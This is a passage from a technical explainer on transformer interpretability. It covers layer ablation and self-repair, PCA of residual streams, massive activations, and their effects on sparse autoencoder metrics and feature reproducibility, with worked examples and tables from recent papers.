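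In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only after it, which separated the effect on later predictions from the effect on the current one. Except for a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect on later layers' writes or on the predictions. The model mostly doesn't reuse what these layers compute at one token when it processes later tokens. The logit lens's predictions also begin to converge on the final prediction about halfway through the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half makes largely independent adjustments to the probabilities for the next token.

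In these experiments, a skipped layer's effect can travel through any number of intermediate layers. Subtracting the layer's write from the input of one later layer at a time, and letting nothing propagate further, shows which layers use the write directly. The pairs of layers that stood out were often far apart in the network, so the layer that uses a write most is not necessarily the next one.

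The sample was only 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Taking a maximum makes the weak effects in the second half more convincing, since no token in the sample showed a large one, but it also means a single unusual token could make a pair of first-half layers look strongly connected. Csordás and colleagues tested other models and warn that their findings may not extend beyond the Llama and Qwen families. Even within these families, Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. Until about layer 40, its layers seemed to work independently of what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens, and then the model began to combine all of it.

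They also found that the models didn't shift work to deeper layers on harder problems. They tested this on 20 examples at each difficulty level of a maths dataset, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in a set of factual questions. They say they can't explain how the models solve the hard problems without this shift.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) repeated the layer-skipping analysis on seven families of protein models, which are transformers trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text. The results for 40 random proteins were much the same as for language models. Skipping many of the late layers barely changed later computation at other positions, and in most families this became clearer as the models got larger. So the pattern isn't limited to language models, but it doesn't hold for every transformer. In ESM3, which takes protein structure as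 well as sequence, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers.

Csordás and colleagues found that removing a layer in the second half of a network hardly changes later writes, but this doesn't establish that the layer's direct effect, which its contribution score measures, is close to its total effect. They measured the change in the whole write, and a change of 5% in a write's overall size could still be large along the one direction that decides the answer. Experiments that measure changes along that direction have found that late layers respond a good deal.

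### When later layers make up the loss

McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete played. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output at the last token with the output it produced on a different prompt, and averaged over 15 replacements.

*The Hydra Effect* found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and might also break later layers that depend on it. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the same answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs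 that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less.

In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response. By that depth, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The very early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, so a contribution score would have missed nearly everything they did.

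The team that first noticed the phenomenon, in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the correct token's logit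 rose when the head was removed.

Part of this repair involves no other component at all. If ablating a head shortens the final state, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains gets larger. With S and S′ for the scale before and after, Rushing and Nanda derive

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect
```

Suppose a token has a logit of 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.4 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11, even though no later layer has changed its write. In the toy model, rescaling instead made the drop slightly larger. The missing write was bigger along the feature than the original total, so the remainder was negative, and rescaling made it more negative. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above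 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's write was replaced with one from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

Rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure rough because such fractions are unstable when the direct effect is small. A few neurons in the MLPs did much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Usually these neurons had been cancelling part of the head's effect, and cancelled less once the head was removed. The neurons involved varied with the text. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

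### Does the repair exist before the damage?

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways the total effect can be zero. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals some value u and a researcher sets it to 0. Under erasure, f always cancels x (f = −x), so the output is 0 with or without x. Under true self-repair, f is 0 when x is present and u when x is missing, so the output is always u. Because this backup contributes nothing while x is present, it can't be detected from the undisturbed run alone.

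Ahmad and colleagues argue that what researchers have called self-repair is mostly of the first kind. They also point out that deleting a component is a poor test because it tries only one alternative value. A component that opposes the signal in proportion to its strength and one that switches on when the signal disappears can look the same after a deletion. They propose varying the signal gradually instead. In the toy model, if the second layer always writes −2/3 of whatever the first layer wrote along the feature, then halving the first write to (1.5, 0) should change the second layer's write along the feature from −2 to −1. The write of a backup that switches on below some threshold would change abruptly at that threshold.

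Ahmad and colleagues tried this on four instruction-tuned models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 downstream directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly, with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which pushed more strongly towards the right answer as the original signal weakened. The other 16 weakened along with the signal.

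The lines fitted to three settings of the signal predicted two new settings fairly well, with out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a smooth response over a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. The lines hold only within the range of values the neurons naturally take. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose downstream directions whose output vectors pointed towards or away from words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other tasks or directions.

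Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The two figures are fractions of different quantities, and the interventions also differ. Swapping one natural value of a neuron for another probably changes the stream's length less than ablating a whole head does.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar gradual response between neighbouring layers. In five of the seven model families they studied, a layer tends to write partly against the layer just before it, even in an undisturbed run. As they scaled the earlier layer's write from zero to double its normal size, the cosine between it and the next layer's write fell almost linearly. When they removed the earlier write, the next layer's write pointed partly in the direction of the missing one. The second layer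 was therefore responding to the first, but they caution that a stream with a whole layer's write missing or doubled never occurs in normal use.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. Their test was the same name-completion task in which researchers first noticed self-repair. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Some heads copy the right name to the last token, and others, called copy-suppression heads, reduce the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the copying heads, they could account for the whole loss:

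```
lost direct contribution = released suppression + response of other components
                           + rescaling + loss at the output
```

For the toy model, with the second layer as the suppressor, this becomes 0.949 = 0.632 + 0 + 0.027 + 0.289, apart from rounding. In GPT-2 XL, with the ten most important copying heads ablated, the first three terms totaled 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by the suppression heads, 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs, and the rest from rescaling.

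The balance depends heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at a point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55, so its output was slightly better than before the damage. The largest, with 12 billion, still ended 0.38 logits lower. One reason is that the small model's suppression heads remove about 1.1 logits in a normal run, against 0.2 in the large one, so they can restore more by suppressing less. The trend also appeared in another model family, OPT, but the results cover only one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured may not hold for every model.

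Self-repair can also occur when components are damaged but not deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in the smallest Pythia model at 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Real backups may exist alongside this standing opposition. Measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates the main components first and then looks for others whose own ablation now has a larger effect. Suppose that ablating A alone lowers a logit by 0.5, ablating B alone changes nothing, and ablating both lowers it by 3. With A gone, B's effect has risen from 0 to 2.5. This method recovered the known backup heads in the name-completion task, and the paper reports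 that it also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same task and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all as counterweights. The other three might work in some other way.

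## What the top principal components capture, and which layers put it there

Scoring each layer's contribution requires a direction to score along. A probe can supply one, but only for a property that someone has already labelled. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. When PCA is run on the stream at one layer, the first component (PC1) can hold most of the variance even though that layer didn't write it. In many language models, PC1 mostly marks a few unusual tokens, and a much earlier layer wrote it.

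### How the analysis works

PCA starts by subtracting the average state from each state. For four made-up states, (5, 6), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 5), the average is (3, 4), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The next step is to build the covariance matrix C. Its entry for two coordinates is the average product of the centred values in those coordinates:

```
C = | 2.5  1.5 |
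    | 1.5  2.5 |
```

The variance of the states along any unit vector v is v · Cv. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C scales without rotating. Here C maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the principal components are (0.707, 0.707), with variance 4, and (0.707, −0.707), with variance 1. The total variance is 5, so PC1 accounts for 80% of it and PC2 for 20%.

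Software usually computes the principal components from a singular value decomposition of the centred data, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) do in *Transformer Dynamics*. The squared singular values are proportional to the variances along the components, so component k explains σ_k² / Σσ² of the total variance.

The components can match real structure in the data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five independent random processes. Each token encoded the outputs of all five as a single integer. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every joint combination takes 242. During training, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell to about 10, far below the 135 that the joint scheme would need. Larger models, with room for either scheme, gave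 similar results. But Shai and colleagues knew what structure to look for because they had built the data, which isn't the case with a language model trained on ordinary text.

### A layer's state and a layer's writes

"PCA at layer 20" could mean PCA on the residual stream after layer 20 or on the vectors that layer 20 writes. If layer 20 wrote nothing, the stream would be the same before and after it, so PCA on the stream would find the same PC1 with the same share of the variance. PCA on the layer's writes would find no variance. We can therefore learn little about a layer from a large PC1 in the stream at that layer.

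Some researchers pool all the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each of its 64 sublayers, at the last token of each text, and ran PCA on all these states together. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, studied six models on simple tasks such as naming capitals. They scaled every state to norm 1, then pooled all tokens and layers. Thirty components accounted for 40–90% of the variance, though Lee and Vijayan note that this doesn't guarantee that the models use those components. Pooling also counts differences between layers as variance, so a component may separate early layers from late ones instead of one text from another.

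### Splitting the variance among layers

To find out which layers produced the variance along a component, score every write along it. Call these scores y_i and their total Y, and count the embedding as one of the writes. The variance of a sum is

```
Var(Y) = Σ_i Var(y_i) + 2 Σ_(i<j) Cov(y_i, y_j)
```

The covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Each covariance term involves two layers, and the simplest rule gives each of them half. Layer i then gets its own variance plus its covariance with every other write, which adds up to its covariance with the total:

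```
share of layer i = Cov(y_i, Y) / Var(Y)
```

The shares add up to 100%, because the covariances with Y add up to Cov(Y, Y), which is Var(Y).

Suppose that layer A's score has variance 9, and layer B writes −2/3 of A's score plus independent noise with variance 1. Then:

```
Var(B)     = (4/9) × 9 + 1 = 5
Cov(A, B)  = −(2/3) × 9    = −6
Var(A + B) = 9 + 5 − 12    = 2

share of A = (9 − 6) / 2   = 150%
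share of B = (5 − 6) / 2   = −50%
```

A layer's share is the slope of a regression of its score on the total, so it can exceed 100%. On tokens where the total is 1 above average, A's score is on average 1.5 above its own average, and B's is 0.5 below.

A layer's share doesn't measure the effect of removing that layer. A's share is 150% of a variance of 2, which is 3, but without B the variance would be 9. Although B's share is negative, half of the variance in the total comes from noise that only B supplied. The total A + B equals A/3 plus this noise, and each part has variance 1.

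Giving each layer half of the covariance term is a convention, and other choices are consistent with the data. If we instead credit layers in the order they run, A gets the 9 it produces alone (450%) and B gets the change from 9 to 2 (−350%). If we start with B, B gets 5 (250%) and A gets −3 (−150%). Averaging the two orders gives A 150% and B −50%, the same as the covariance split. This match holds for any number of layers if we average over all possible orders, which makes the covariance split a fair convention.

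### Massive activations

In many language models, one or two MLPs account for nearly all the variance along PC1 in the middle layers because they write extremely large values at a few tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They count an entry of the stream as a massive activation if it is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 entries qualified. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median entry was 0.2. Other models have massive activations at different tokens, including words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B.

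The values of these massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, the two models they tested performed as well as before, but setting them to zero made both models collapse. Attention heads in later layers put much of their attention on the tokens with massive activations, and researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after the massive activation appears, the whole residual stream vector at such a token keeps nearly the same norm through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction across different inputs.

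Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations to specific layers by examining each sublayer's output. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in the second layer writes them and the MLP in the 31st writes their approximate negative. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the MLPs in the fourth and fifth layers write them, and sublayers in the last two layers remove them. The contributions of the sublayers in between to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

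Massive activations last so long because the residual stream carries them forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested this by removing the residual connections. Massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly didn't persist through the network.

In the gated MLP of Llama 2 7B, two nearly parallel readings of the input multiply each other at these tokens. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues show, the output in an affected coordinate is then approximately

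```
λ (s · x)²
```

where x is the MLP's normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number. If the input extends twice as far along s, the output is four times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become large at once and in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the MLP's input controls whether a token gets massive activations. The MLP writes the huge vector, but earlier writes help to determine which tokens receive it.

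Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the idea that they compensate for a conflict between the stream's two roles, serving as working memory and holding the final answer. Giving a model a separate stream for each role didn't remove them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. So a model that has learned to use massive activations may collapse without them, even though other models work without them from the start.

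### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can outweigh all the others. For example, a residual stream might have 1,000 coordinates, where the first is 1,000 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, and the other 999 vary independently with variance 1 each. The first coordinate then has variance 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, so PC1 points along it and accounts for 9,900 / 10,899, or 91%, of the total variance.

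Suppose an early MLP wrote the 1,000, and a middle layer adds 5 at the same tokens. The middle layer's share of the variance along PC1 is 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%, and the early MLP accounts for the rest. A measurement of PC1 after the middle layer would therefore almost entirely reflect what the early MLP wrote.

The covariance split gives more extreme numbers near the end of the network. If we ignore the 5 and a late MLP writes −980 at these tokens, the value falls from 1,000 to 20. The early MLP's share along this coordinate is then 1,000 / 20, or 5,000%, and the late MLP's is −4,900%. The early write hasn't changed. The percentages are so large only because the total is now small, and the coordinate holds just 0.4% of the stream's variance.

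In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured PC1's share at each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers (numbered from 0), using about 65,700 tokens from 88 articles.

| State | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| After layer 0 | 9.8% |
| After layer 1 | 21.0% |
| After layer 2 | 59.4% |
| After layer 3 | 92.7% |
| After layer 6 | 92.4% |
| After layer 9 | 78.1% |
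| After layer 10 | 45.4% |
| After layer 11 | 64.0% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% |

Networks of the same design with random weights had a share of about 4–5% at every layer, so the rise comes from training.

To find where PC1 came from, Delisle and Tan looked for the two earlier MLPs with the largest average output along it. For PC1 in the middle of Pythia-160M, these were in layers 0 and 3, and the large jump in the table also comes by layer 3. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they were in layers 3 and 4. These are the fourth and fifth layers, since numbering starts at 0, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the same two from the massive activations themselves. The source was later in Gemma-2-2B, where the two MLPs were in layers 7 and 11 of 26.

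The fall from 64% to 6% at the end of Pythia-160M comes from normalisation, not from a new write. Normalisation brings every token's state to about the same length, so a token whose state was 100 times longer than the others no longer adds 10,000 times as much to the variance. Dividing each token's writes by that token's own frozen scale has the same effect on contribution scores. Splitting the raw variance can therefore rank the layers very differently from splitting the normalised variance, although both splits are exact.

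### What PC1 says about the text

In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a token's PC1 score and the norm of its state. They also trained probes on four text-classification tasks, two of them about the sentiment of reviews. Using GPT-2's full states, averaged over the tokens of each text, the probes had a mean accuracy of 80.0%. Removing PC1 made no difference, and PC1 alone gave 38%. If someone runs PCA on every token in a set of film reviews, PC1 may well separate the tokens by the norm of their states rather than by the sentiment of the reviews.

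An obvious remedy is to leave out the first token, where massive activations are so common. This works in some models and fails in others, as Delisle and Tan's measurements show for texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
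| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The start marker is a special token that the software usually puts before the text. With the marker, Llama-3.1-8B has almost all its massive activations there, so dropping that one token per text keeps them from dominating PC1. Without the marker, other tokens still dominate PC1 after the first is dropped. The same model can therefore give 3% or 91% depending on a software setting that a paper might not mention. Checking which tokens have the highest scores along PC1 is safer than assuming that dropping the first one is enough.

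### What a high variance score can hide

A dominant PC1 also distorts the fraction of variance unexplained, the usual measure of how well a sparse autoencoder works. This fraction is the autoencoder's squared error divided by the variance of the states.

The squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and so does the variance. Delisle and Tan write w₁ for PC1's share of the variance (it has nothing to do with a layer's write). The total fraction unexplained is then a weighted average:

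```
U_total = w₁ · U_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · U_rest
```

Autoencoders reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so U_PC1 is close to zero and the first term nearly disappears. Dividing by U_total and by (1 − w₁) leaves

```
U_rest / U_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)
```

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ was 99.888%, so the formula predicts a ratio of about 893, and the measured ratio was 891.5. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In GPT-2, the ratio was about 32, and the autoencoders explained 99.6% of the total variance but left 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The formula was accurate to within 0.2% for all nine models tested.

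Autoencoders released by other groups are often less affected. Delisle and Tan found median ratios of only 1.02–1.05 for three collections and 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2. The median for Qwen Scope was nearly 99, but this comparison is a little unfair because Qwen Scope's developers had removed states with extreme norms from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such states from the test, dropping about 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers, the ratio at those layers fell to about 1.03.

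### Why autoencoders build PC1 differently each time

Delisle and Tan mainly studied TopK autoencoders, which rebuild each state from at most a fixed number of features, here 64. The training objective includes only the reconstruction error, so it does not penalize large feature activations.

This leaves many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. If PC1 is (1, 0) and the state to rebuild is (12, 0), a single feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 12 will do. So will two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 10, because

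```
10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)
```

The parts of the two features outside PC1 cancel. The features could tilt away from PC1 at another angle, and in a real stream they could tilt towards any of hundreds of other directions. Delisle and Tan prove that there are infinitely many exact solutions, including pairs of solutions whose features point in almost unrelated directions. The random starting weights determine which solution training reaches.

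This matters because researchers often rank features by how much the language model's loss rises when they set a feature to zero. Removing one of the two features above leaves (6, −8), which halves the PC1 value and changes the other coordinate from 0 to −8. Delisle and Tan took the 50 top-ranked features and, one feature at a time, removed only the part outside PC1. In four models, this caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. These features ranked high mostly because removing them broke the cancellation, and only a little because it removed their contribution to PC1.

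In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. We would expect the reverse if the top-ranked features were important.

If the cause is the lack of a penalty on large activations, adding one should help. In the example, a penalty on total activation would favor the single feature, which has a total of 12, over the pair, which has a total of 20. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty for GPT-2, the proportion of top-ranked features that recurred between runs rose from 6% to 95%. Reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%.

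This is good evidence that the training objective causes the disagreement. The autoencoder still used many features partly aligned with PC1, rather than switching to a single feature aligned with it. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50 features. Different runs now found mostly the same ones.

### Removing PC1 first

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting each state's component along PC1, training the autoencoder on the remainder, and adding the component back before the state returns to the language model. With this change, the proportion of top-ranked features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where those features had been less reproducible than average.

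The new method also reduced the reconstruction error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the state. When the autoencoder's output replaced Qwen's real states, prediction loss rose 44% less with the new method.

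Removing PC1 did not affect most features. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features recurred between runs even after the removal. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 held just 11% of the variance, the top-ranked features were already reproducible and removing PC1 did not help. Removing more components made little further difference. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave 74–90%.

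The same subtraction works for a per-layer split, because removing PC1 from the state is the same as removing it from every write and adding up what is left. The remainder therefore still divides exactly among the layers. Suppose PC1 holds 93% of the variance, and one early MLP supplies all of it plus 4% of the remaining variance. That MLP accounts for 93.3% of the total variance, but only 4% once PC1 is removed.

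## Whether high-variance directions are the ones the model uses

Once massive activations are set aside, the remaining components can be ranked by variance. If 50 components hold 90% of the variance in a layer's writes, they account for about 90% of what the layer does only if three conditions hold. The variance along a direction has to reflect how much the model stores there, later layers have to read directions roughly in proportion to their variance, and the sample of text has to resemble the text the model will process in use.

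### Variance and reading weight

A later head or neuron reads the stream by taking dot products with its own weight vectors. Call one of these vectors r. Scores along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the variance of what it reads splits without any covariance terms:

```
Var(r · h) = Σ_k λ_k (r · v_k)²
```

Here λ_k is the variance along component v_k, and (r · v_k)² is the reader's squared weight on that component. A variance share accounts for λ_k but not for this weight.

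Suppose the stream has two coordinates. The first is 3 for reviews in English and −3 for reviews in French, and the second is 1 for sarcastic reviews and −1 for sincere ones. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so PC1 is the language direction, with 90% of the total variance. The input to a neuron with weights (1, 3) has a variance of 9 × 1² = 9 from language and 1 × 3² = 9 from sarcasm, so the two affect it equally. PC1 has no effect on a neuron with weights (0, 3).

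### Features with equal roles and unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they knew exactly how much each feature mattered. The simplest was a stand-alone four-layer MLP with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The first output had to match the value of a single input, which is easy to learn. The second had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is much harder. The trained network got both right on every held-out example. Each feature determined one output, and a linear map computed both outputs from the last hidden layer.

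*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature's value predicted over 50% of the variance in that hidden layer, while the hard feature's value predicted only about 5%. A tenfold difference in variance means the signals differ in size by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The output weights can make up for this by being 3.2 times as large for the hard feature.

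PCA on this layer would mislead anyone who didn't already know about the hard feature, because the top two components split the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one.

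They also checked that the network used the directions they found. Adding or subtracting a multiple of one feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input and left the other feature's answer unchanged, unless the change along the hard direction was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to flip the hard feature's answers, as expected if the output weights amplify a small signal.

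Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance along it kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a feature like "the sum is odd" can be computed in several ways, each with different intermediate results, which spreads the computation over more directions. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of its inputs.

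The variance a feature took up also depended on factors even less related to its use by the model. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance near the output.

PCA doesn't always understate hard features, so one can't correct for all this by assuming that it does. In some image networks with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, nesting depth accounted for the most variance in the encoder, and the type of the first bracket accounted for the most in the later part of the network.

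These networks are small and have only a few hand-made features, so the tenfold gap can't be used as an estimate for language models. It does show that a feature's variance alone is not enough to establish its importance.

### How many components a language model needs

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a language model's performance depends on the top components. They collected 10 million vectors of each type from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed text from SlimPajama, a large dataset. They left out vectors whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean, which should exclude most massive activations.

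They started by replacing the vectors with zeros, then put back the principal components in order of variance and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

```
fraction recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with top k) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)
```

If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 with zeros, and falls to 3.005 with the top k components, the fraction recovered is 0.495 / 0.5, or 99%.

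They also measured effective rank, which is roughly how many directions the vectors fill. To compute it, they divided each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, took the entropy of the resulting fractions, and raised e to that power. If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of directions. The four made-up states in the last section have variances of 4 and 1, so their singular values are in the ratio 2 to 1 and their effective rank is 1.89 out of 2, even though PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance.

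| Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank, share of width | Components for over 99% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attention writes | about 60% | 39.1% (about 1,600 of 4,096) |
| MLP writes | about 90% | 95.3% (about 3,900) |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% (about 3,970) |

Ranking by variance works best for attention writes, where the lowest 60% of components hardly affect the loss, but that still leaves 1,600 components, far more than "a few". For MLP writes and the stream, leaving out even the lowest 5% or so loses about 1% of the recovery. The test is also more lenient for the stream. Zeroing the stream removes everything the first half of the network has computed, which should do far more damage than zeroing one sublayer's write, so 1% of that damage is a larger absolute increase in the loss.

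Wang and colleagues traced the low rank of attention writes partly to the output matrix W_O, which turns the heads' joined results z into the write. For a unit direction e in the stream, let v = W_O e. Then

```
Var(write along e) = ‖v‖² × Var(z along v)
```

The first factor depends only on the weights. If W_O sends very little into direction e, the write has little variance there, whatever the heads compute. The measured variance of the top components mostly followed what the heads computed, while the steep drop in variance among the lowest components came mainly from W_O.

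Their intuitive explanation is that the heads write into overlapping parts of the stream. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads can write along at most 64 independent directions, and 12 × 64 equals the stream's width of 768, so the heads could fill the stream only if none of their directions overlapped. Any overlap leaves other directions empty or nearly empty. A low-variance direction is safe to ignore if nothing writes to it, but small variance in MLP writes usually has a different cause.

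### The direction that decides the next token

The unembedding reads the final state directly, so it offers a simple test of whether the model reads along high-variance directions. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured the angle between the unembedding vector of the token a model was about to predict and the main axes of variance across prompts. Averaged over layers and ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was 83.8° for short-answer questions, 86.7° for story openings, and 85.8° for a mixture of languages, code and other material.

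Nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, so most of a model's variation could lie away from the prediction direction by chance. Guda suggests instead that models keep it away so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random vector, each averages 1/d. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, this gives a typical angle of 89.1° to a single axis. The squared cosines add up across axes, so the angle to a subspace spanned by several axes is smaller, about 86.9° for 12 axes and 84.3° for 40.

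Most of the measured angle is therefore what unrelated directions would give, and its difference from chance depends on how many axes are counted. The angle is weak evidence that training pushes variance away from the prediction. At the last layer, the angle for short-answer questions fell to about 73°. A random direction would reach that angle only with a subspace of about 350 axes, so the main axes of variance at that layer are more closely aligned with the prediction than expected by chance.

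The 86.7° angle is evidence against inferring use from variance, even though it is at chance level. At that angle, only 0.3% of the prediction vector's squared length lies along the main variance axes. Keeping only those axes would therefore discard nearly all of the direction that sets the winning token's logit.

### Scrambling directions in order of variance

Guda also tested what happens when a model loses the information along its high-variance directions. After setting aside the prediction direction, Guda ran PCA across the story openings and grouped the remaining directions by variance. Guda then applied a fixed random rotation to the stream's values within one group, about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation. This scrambled the values but preserved their combined size.

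| Directions scrambled | Unchanged tokens before the output differs | Outputs that differ from the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 by variance | 1.2 | 64.0% |
| Next 16 | 5.6 | 28.2% |
| Next 33–51 | 6.5 | 23.1% |

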